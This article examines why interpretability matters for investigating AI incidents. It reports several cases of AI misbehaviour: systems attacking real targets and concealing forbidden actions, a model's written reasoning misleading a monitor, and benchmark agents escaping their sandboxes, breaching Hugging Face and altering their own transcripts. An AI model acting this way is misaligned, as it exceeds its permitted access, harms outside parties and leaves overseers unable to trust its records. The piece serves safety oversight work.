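On December 3, 2026, Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved towards near-term safety work. One reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why and explain it publicly. Investigators often need to know what a model was thinking when it acted, or which part of its situation drove the decision. Lindsey considers both natural questions for interpretability. The September assessment suggests that resampling is also suited to both, and for now is the better way to answer the second.

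Lindsey also argues that as models improve, more of their reasoning may go unwritten. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its latest models, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, researchers will learn less from black-box methods such as reading transcripts, and a weak signal from activations could become the best one available.

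Potts wanted a long-term investment for this situation, which also affects companies' own safety arguments. In one risk report, Anthropic bases part of its argument on the claim that its model had limited ability to reason opaquely, and lists the white-box evidence separately as "exploratory" investigations. As models get better at reasoning without writing it down, developers can rely less on that claim and will have to rely more on the exploratory evidence.

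The argument doesn't show that white-box methods are ready for the job. In September's tests, Mythos 5's reasoning had already misled Anthropic's offline monitor, a language model that reviews transcripts. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the reasoning and about 50% when it saw only the rest of the transcript. Part of the remedy was therefore to pay more attention to what Mythos 5 did. Lindsey's team now plans to work on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research into how models think and generalise. Monitoring unspoken misalignment will require a way to score a monitor when neither the transcript nor the model's answers reveal the truth.

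### Who gets to look inside

Nearly all the white-box evidence about released commercial models comes from the companies that built them. They choose the cases, run the tools and decide what to publish. Anthropic has been fairly candid about weak results, and it released code and trained NLAs for open models, so outsiders can test the method. But outsiders can't use these releases to check a claim about Mythos 5, because they don't have access to its activations.

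Outside investigators may have little evidence to work with, as an incident at OpenAI shows. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used. METR found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, each in minor ways, and couldn't rule out more skilful tampering that it had missed.

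Activations would have been valuable here, since the written record was unreliable. But METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. By Henry's count, the words "activation" and "interpretability" appear nowhere in METR's 91 pages or OpenAI's 51. Henry concludes that the model looked unreadable because nobody had read it. That may be too hopeful, since Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over long periods in complicated environments. OpenAI was also missing a more basic safeguard, its current monitoring of written reasoning, which it believes would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach.

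METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The white-box evidence was therefore not METR's main reason for agreeing.

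Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to conduct a more detailed outside investigation of all four Claude incidents. The investigation will initially last eight weeks, and METR will have access to further transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. Anthropic's description of the agreement doesn't mention activations.
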